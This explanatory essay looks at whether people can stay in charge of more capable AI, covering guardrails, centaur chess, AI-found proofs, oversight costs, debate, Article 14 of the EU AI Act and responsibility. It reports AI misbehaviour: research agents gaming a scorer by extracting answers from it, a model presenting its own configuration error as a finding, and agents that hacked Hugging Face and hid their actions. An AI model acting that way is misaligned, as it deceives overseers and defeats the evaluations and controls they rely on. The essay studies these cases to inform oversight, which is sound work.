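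When used as a guardrail, the model compares the odds of harm if an agent acts with the odds if it does not, and blocks the action if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold, α. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the chance of a data leak is 1 per cent without the patch and 5 per cent with it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of about 5.2, whose logarithm is 1.65. The guardrail would block the patch at a threshold of 1 but allow it at 2. A rise from one in a million to five in a million gives 1.61, nearly the same figure, so the right threshold depends on how bad the harm would be.

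Such a guardrail could examine every action without the fatigue people feel when approving hundreds of requests. But someone has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the threshold, and those are choices about aims. *AI Safety* also recommends combining the predictions with independent verification and controls on the whole system, which seems wise for a method that nobody has yet proved in practice.

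The formal argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, says in its release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its current research is heading towards such agents. This is roughly the path Gwern predicted, although LawZero intends to put the agency in separate code that people can audit. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. For now, a practitioner who wants to direct an AI has to use one trained in the ordinary way.

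### When the director is the danger

An AI with no goals of its own can still do great harm if the person directing it has bad goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a person could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve something, acting on the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. They look to technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this. A person could use Karnofsky's tool in the same way.

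Obedient AI also removes an obstacle that wrongdoers used to face. A company director who wanted to hide debts once needed an accountant's help, and the accountant could refuse or report him. A fully obedient agent would change the figures. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, so the practitioner works within limits that someone else has set. She may find those limits irritating when they block legitimate work, but a model without them would also help the fraudster.

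Autonomy doesn't prevent misuse, since a malicious person can also give an autonomous agent its first instruction. It may well make misuse worse, because someone who has to define and check each part of a fraud can run only a limited number at once, while an agent that needs no further attention can run thousands. This advantage of directed AI shrinks as people hand over longer tasks.

Honest mistakes are probably more common. If the accountant had told her agent to ignore any delivery without an invoice, an obedient agent would have understated the company's debts every month without warning her. An agent that pointed out the problem and waited for her answer would have served her better. She would still make the decision, which she couldn't do if the agent quietly corrected the rule, even when the correction was right.

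A fraudster would ignore the objection, so the check on him has to come from someone he does not control. Many companies already require two people to approve a large payment. They could apply the same rule to any irreversible action by an agent.

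## Can a person stay in charge of an AI that is better and faster at the work?

A person can stay in charge of an AI that is better at the work if she can state what she wants and check the result without redoing it. A computer can now do most of the checking in mathematics, but most other work has no such check. Keeping a person in charge also takes time, which gives competitors a reason to do without one.

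### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with a computer's help. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* places the first Advanced Chess match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games, and both could consult a chess program and a large database of past games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

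Freestyle chess tournaments let any combination of people and computers enter. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat teams of strong grandmasters with the help of three computers. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1685 would score roughly one point in 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

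Kasparov put their win down to their method of getting engines to look deeply into the right positions, which he said outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding and other teams' faster hardware. People who favour human–AI teams have cited the result ever since. The advantage did not last. *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists the Rajlich team among the later winners, in June 2006. Vasik Rajlich wrote Rybka, the leading engine of the time, so knowing engines may already have counted for more than knowing chess. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams with a person still won more games than engines playing alone, by 53 to 42. In a similar event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first.

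Correspondence chess is now the main place where people and engines play together at the highest level. Players have days for each move and may use any engine they like. In recent world championship finals, they have drawn well over 90 per cent of their games. When Jon Edwards took the title in 2022, very few of the finalists won a game.

The draws may mean that the people add nothing, or that both sides now play almost perfectly and leave no mistakes to exploit. A player still chooses the opening and decides which lines the engine should analyze overnight, but an opponent who does the same with a similar engine can hold the draw. Either way, a person can improve very little, as the break-even condition for reviewers would predict for an AI that is almost always right.

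People could still improve on engines' play for perhaps 15 or 20 years after an engine had beaten the best human player. That period ended, so chess is good evidence against the idea that a person with an AI will always do better than the AI alone. We can't infer from chess how long the same period will last in other fields, but it may be much shorter where models improve faster than chess engines did.

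We also learn little from it about choosing aims, because the rules fix the aim of the game. People lost a share in the execution, which here means choosing the moves. A father who wants an engine to give his nine-year-old an enjoyable game still has to tell it so, however strong it is, because otherwise it will play to win and beat her in twenty moves.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is more open-ended than chess, because someone has to choose which questions are worth asking. In October 2026, AI models began to answer some questions that researchers had worked on for decades.

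One concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best algorithm needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

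An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". People had posed the problem about 25 years earlier, but nobody directed the solution.

The person's part was nearly as small when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. His messages from then on were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a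 new lower bound related to it, which two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined. Sumner set the aim and kept Claude working, but Claude decided that the lower bound was worth writing up, a judgment Sumner could not have made himself.

People had a larger role in two other cases. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of Google DeepMind agents proved part of a set of predictions about number systems where a number can have more than one factorisation. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

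*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had believed that this takes essentially n² steps, and the paper lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring the fixed overhead of a more complicated method. The result matters because many hardness results depended on the assumption that no such saving was possible.

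Experts can thus still improve a proof they did not find. Another run of the model might also have simplified the proof, though, and nobody has tested how much the improvement depends on the experts.

People also have to work out what a result is good for. OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time as Anthropic's. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every combination. The version that reaches the best bound in OpenAI's paper needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits that the paper does not give. On any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm just tries every combination. Theorists can learn from the result whether the hypothesis is true, but an airline can't use it to schedule its crews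 faster.

### Checking the statement while a computer checks the proof

Both refutations came with proofs in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how brilliant or strange it is.

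The person then needs to check only that the formal statement expresses what she meant and that nobody has slipped in an extra assumption. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Intent and execution are unusually easy to separate here, because she can read the statement and its definitions while a computer verifies the proof. This works even if the AI that wrote the proof is a much better mathematician than she is.

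Reading the statement still takes skill, because Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. With non-negative whole numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean, and a valid proof of it would then not prove the intended result. Szeider checked the Lean statement behind OpenAI's refutation and found that it correctly states the intended result, although with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem.

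This kind of check needs an aim that someone can write down exactly and a result that follows by logic alone. Even if a computer had proved that the accountant's reconciliation script followed all four of her rules, the £8,400 of boxes would still have been missing from September's accounts, because her rules did not mention deliveries without an invoice. The surveyor is in a weaker position still, since no proof can establish that a wall will dry out.

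Partial checks are more common. A program can test whether code runs, whether columns add up and whether a quotation appears in its source. These checks catch many mistakes in execution, so a practitioner should automate as many of them as she can and keep her attention for the aim.

### Agents that outperformed researchers

For many tasks, nobody can prove an answer right, but a program can score it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a problem of this kind from AI safety research. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

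The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. For example, if the weak model reaches 60 per cent accuracy and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

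The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked for a total of 800 hours, started with the researchers' code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. But the gap is too wide for these advantages alone to explain.

A little human direction helped a lot. When the researchers gave each agent a different broad area to explore, the team improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without assigned areas, the agents were soon all trying the same few approaches. More detailed direction made results worse in early trials, where agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no set procedure, partly because they could not stop to run a quick test of a doubtful idea. This counts against designs in which the practitioner plans every step, at least when the agent is strong and a program can score the result.

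The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a set of mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. In a set of coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

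The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. The agents pursued the score rather than the aim the researchers had chosen, and the differences between the two became visible only afterwards.

The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one worked on new mathematics and coding data, while another failed on the code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. The practitioner therefore has to keep comparing the score with what she wanted and change the scoring when the two diverge, which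 is harder than stating an aim once.

For now, the researchers can understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers expect this to change if developers reward only results, because agents could then find methods that work but nobody can understand.

### Work that no program can score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, which can't be scored automatically. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the standard it expects of employees, with 100 per cent meaning that it could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

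Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a score of 65 per cent means the task failed, because someone must still find and fix each fault. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

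*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

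Models can refute a famous hypothesis and yet fail to write a short research article to Epoch's standard. A proof checker rejects every wrong attempt at a refutation, so a model can fail thousands of times with little harm, but no similar tool rejects a dull finding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), another Epoch report, gives early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI R&D either.

But an employer should not count on this gap lasting. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the standard. Epoch can tell when a model reaches that standard only because its staff know what good work looks like.

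### The cost of waiting for a person

Even a practitioner who improves every result slows the work down. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a person spends one hour of a ten-hour task directing and an AI takes over the other nine, p is 0.9. An AI that is 100 times faster does its nine hours of work in 5.4 minutes, so the whole task takes 1.09 hours, about nine times faster than before. If the AI also takes over the directing at the same speed, the task takes six minutes, which is 100 times faster than before.

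| AI's speed compared with a person | Speed-up with one hour of direction | Speed-up without the person | Her share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 1,000 | 99% |

If the person stays involved, the speed-up remains below 10 times, however fast the AI becomes. When the AI is only twice as fast as a person, an employer gains little by removing her. When it is 100 times as fast, her part accounts for nearly all the time the work still takes.

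The practitioner can direct other tasks while the AI works on the first, but this barely helps. If each task needs an hour of her direction, she finishes at most one an hour, which is still only 10 times her rate of one every ten hours when she worked alone.

Shortening her hour would help more. Cutting it to 30 minutes raises the speed-up from 9.2 to about 17, while making the AI ten times faster raises it only to 9.9. Better models may shorten her hour somewhat. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests the human part of a job also shrinks as models improve.

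Directing many tasks at once saves the most time. If an hour spent on a skill file covers 100 similar tasks, each takes 36 seconds of her time and 5.4 minutes of the AI's. The work goes 100 times faster, the same speed-up as removing her from a single task. This works much better for the surveyor's damp reports than for choosing a factory site, where every case needs its own hour.

The slowest part of the work is often waiting for results, not the person directing it. The surveyor waits six months to see whether a wall has dried, and the farmer gets one harvest a year. An hour of thought at the start barely delays their answer, but can easily decide whether they waste the season. The argument that a person slows the work down is strongest when the work happens entirely on computers and mistakes are easy to spot and undo. Software and financial trading come closest, though a trading mistake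 can be very expensive.

### Will competition remove the person?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pressure applies to society as a whole. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in these roles, organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it. But institutions would have less and less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less power to change course, even if no AI seized power. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' work.

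The argument holds even if the AI is no better than a person at choosing aims. A business in a competitive market must make money to survive, so profit works rather like the fixed goal of a chess game. An owner may also want to spare the soil or train juniors, but a rival whose agents pursue profit alone can undercut her. Competition therefore threatens unprofitable aims, which are often the ones that most need a person to insist on them.

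The pressure to remove the person depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose the accountant spends an hour checking each job, her time costs £60 an hour, and one job in 500 contains a £50,000 mistake that only she would catch. Each hour then saves £100 on average, so a firm that removes her loses money, provided it has to pay for its own mistakes. Liability makes firms pay for damage they would otherwise leave to others. The financial reason to keep her weakens as AI improves. If only one job in 1,000 contains such a mistake, her hour saves £50, which is less than it costs.

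Regulation can keep a person in place even then. A rule that every firm must have a qualified person approve certain decisions takes away the advantage of removing that person. The rule works only where the regulator can enforce it, and a firm can comply by hiring someone who approves decisions without reviewing them. A government may also relax its rules if it fears falling behind a country that has none.

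Customers may also insist on people. Far more people follow chess tournaments between humans than between engines, even though the engines would beat all the human players. That is encouraging, but chess fans want to watch people play. Someone who needs her accounts done mostly wants them to be right, and she can't easily tell whether a person directed the work or just signed it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more human work to be controlling AI, including specifying tasks, monitoring and auditing. In their view, businesses will want this control because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth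 using. They point to self-driving cars, where careless companies fell behind after accidents.

They also expected few real-world tasks in which AI would outperform people by as much as it did in chess. Mathematical results from late 2026 have weakened that prediction, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch's results fit their view better. Their argument about incentives is strongest where accidents are visible and the company gets the blame, as with cars. It is weaker for harm that builds up slowly or falls on outsiders, which is the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

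Competition will probably remove people first from work where mistakes do little harm, and more slowly from work where firms have to answer for serious harm. The two sides disagree most about what happens after that. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over aims as well as methods, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep the job of controlling aims.

### Judging work beyond one's own ability

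To keep that job, the practitioner would need some way to judge work she could not have done herself. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight, and it commonly uses AI to help a person evaluate an AI. One model can point out flaws in another's answer, or split a long argument into pieces small enough for her to check. The problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents belongs to the same field, because a good solution would let a strong model learn reliably from a weaker supervisor.

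In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters could read the stories, and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help.

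That is a large gain, but reading comprehension is a favorable test. A genuine quotation often settles such a question, and the judges could understand the text and only lacked access to it. A dispute over a proof or a drug trial might depend on a point that the judge can't follow, however clearly both sides explain it. Two copies of the same model may also share a mistake, in which case neither will produce an objection to it.

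Debate might still help with choices that have no right answer, such as how to measure productivity in the Greenfields trial. A second agent arguing for the other measure would at least have shown the analysts that they had a choice.

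## Who answers for the result, and what does the law require?

A common argument for keeping a person in charge of an AI is that someone must answer for the result, and an AI cannot. A person can take responsibility for a decision, explain it and face a penalty if she was careless. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had real control over what went wrong.

### Why an AI cannot answer for its work

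If the accountant signs false accounts, her employer can dismiss her, a client may sue and her professional body can expel her. Knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. These threats don't work on an AI agent, because it has no money, job or licence to lose. A developer can retrain a model after a mistake, but that doesn't compensate whoever suffered the loss.

However, a person harmed by an AI's mistake can often get compensation even when nobody directed the AI, as long as the company behind it is liable and can pay. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's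 answer.

The practitioner is the one in the partnership who could have decided differently and can say why she didn't, but her explanation may be less reliable than it sounds. Few analysts in the Greenfields trial mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, so even a sincere account would have left out a major cause of the choice.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

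One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Many early accounts blamed them, although they had not chosen what the panel displayed.

The person closest to an accident may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving, and had stopped sending a second employee in each car. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she received three years' probation.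 She neglected her job, but Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

A practitioner who directs an AI has more control than a safety driver, so she can fairly answer for more. The accountant wrote the four reconciliation rules, and leaving out deliveries without an invoice was her mistake. She is less responsible for the agent's decision to select records by invoice date, because she never saw it. If she had missed the error after her employer gave her ten minutes and a one-page summary, it would have been unfair to blame her alone. The surveyor should not have to answer for a report that someone else's agent wrote from her skill file after she left the firm, whoever owns the file.

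The people most at risk are those with formal authority over a decision and little real authority. Their signature makes them easy to blame.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to turn human oversight into a legal duty. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

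- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authorities can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties. An employee who oversees the system for a deployer does not face those fines, which gives her some protection against becoming a crumple zone, though her employer can still blame her internally.

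The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent get past both (0.4 × 0.4). The second check adds much less if the same resemblance misleads both people.

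High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The second is AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including much diagnostic software. The accountant's reconciliation and the surveyor's damp reports belong to neither group, so Article 14 would not apply to them. A system for a listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies.

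The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reasons include delays in setting technical standards and appointing national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept the Act's core requirements. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

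Some systems will stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. A provider that first sells a CV-screening system in November 2027 can still sell the same model to private employers in 2029 without meeting those rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendments also remove AI in machinery from the direct scope of the rules, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing product law protects people at least as well.

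The amendments also weakened companies' more general duty to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need to be competent once the postponed rules apply.

Article 14 covers monitoring, interpreting and stopping a system, but not who sets its aims. A bank could comply fully even if its loan officers had no part in choosing how the system they oversee defines a good borrower.

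### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote his description of these policies as "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

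Suppose a council is considering software that would flag 1,000 benefit claims a year as fraudulent, 200 of them wrongly. Councillors would normally reject it, but they approve it because the supplier says caseworkers will review every flag and catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, leaving 20. If the caseworkers catch only 30 per cent, 140 people wrongly lose their benefits. The promise of review contributed to this harm, because without it the council would not have bought the software. The council can also blame the caseworkers for the mistakes they missed.

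Green proposes shifting the burden of proof from critics to the public agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His claim about people's abilities is too broad if it covers every kind of oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who are better than the AI at a task usually improve on its results. But an agency can't assume that its overseers are better, so it has good reason to test how they and the AI perform together before relying on them. Sweden's breast-screening trial did this by measuring what radiologists and software achieved together.

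The remedy has drawbacks too. Trials take time, and if officials need evidence to adopt an algorithm but not to keep an existing process, they may keep a process that makes worse decisions. Green was writing about governments, and a private firm has no public to approve its choice, so a regulator or insurer would have to ask for the evidence.

Article 14 meets part of his objection, because it requires a provider to do more than put a person next to the system. But it does not set a share of mistakes that the overseer must catch or require a trial with real overseers. Technical standards could add such a test.

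### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when people use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system look as good as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment.

Their criticism begins with the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, sensor readings travel to an operator and her instructions travel back to the motors, forming an actual loop. But when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop", he means only that she will receive information, and usually nobody expects her to act on it. A bank that describes a loan officer as "in the loop" may therefore suggest that she controls decisions when she only sees them.

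Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who meets the phrase ask whether the person is helping to train the system or taking part in decisions. If she takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect she is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. If she has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. They also want researchers to look at what the person can see, when she can intervene and how often she overrides the AI.

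Calling a decision human-directed can help a company legally. EU data protection law gives people special rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company has a reason to add a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made those rights harder to avoid in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

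The test for an evident effect needs care, because a useful overseer may rarely do anything visible. The accountant's checks were worth their cost even though only one job in 500 contained a mistake that she alone would catch. Someone who studied 100 of those jobs would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and might conclude that she was there for show. Planting a few mistakes would test her more fairly and in less time. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

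### Microsoft's draft code

The overseer's power to stop an AI also depends on the AI complying. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that under the code a model must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, expand its goals beyond what operators asked for, or conceal its actions. Any agents it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict. Users and operators cannot override certain prohibitions, such as the one on helping with cyberattacks.

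The draft ranks human control above finishing the task. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must treat any violation of the code as a failure. If the accountant's agent had no permission to open the delivery records, it would have to stop and tell her, even if it could finish the job with a colleague's password. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, explained the urgency by citing a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

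Microsoft also rejects legal personhood for AI. This matters for accountability because a company whose AI was a legal person would have a better chance of succeeding with Air Canada's defence.

Microsoft published the draft without having used it in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well a model would follow it. The company asked for six weeks of public comments and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Even if a model always stopped when told to, someone would still have to notice that it should stop.

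### When is it fair to hold the person responsible?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a public statement of principles, asks that people have both "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems. An employer can grant authority simply by stating it, but must spend money to provide capacity, which requires expertise, a judgement formed independently of the AI, and enough time and information to use them.

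| What the person needs | What the AI Act will require for high-risk systems | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Competent, trained overseers | Can she judge a sample of cases without the AI? |
| Independent judgement | Design that helps her stay aware of over-reliance | Does she sometimes reach a view before seeing the AI's? |
| Time | No minimum, only "necessary support" | How long does a proper check take, and how long does she get? |
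| Information | Output she can interpret, and known limits | Can she see the original records as well as the AI's summary? |
| Power to refuse | Authority to override and stop the system | What happened to the last person who refused? |

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the accountant must approve 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can do only 16 and must sign the other 44 without checking them. A warning about over-reliance would not help her much, because she may already know she relies on the agent too much.

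A lack of information can be even more damaging. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, many because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was faulty conventional software, not AI. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible for the shortfalls, but they could not examine the underlying records well enough to prove the system wrong.

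When one of these conditions is missing, responsibility should shift towards whoever could have supplied it. An employer who sets an impossible quota should answer for the unchecked files, and a provider who hides a known weakness should answer for the mistakes it causes. The practitioner can still fairly be held responsible for signing work she knew she had not checked, if she could safely have refused. The accountant should sign for the 16 files and tell her employer that nobody has checked the other 44.
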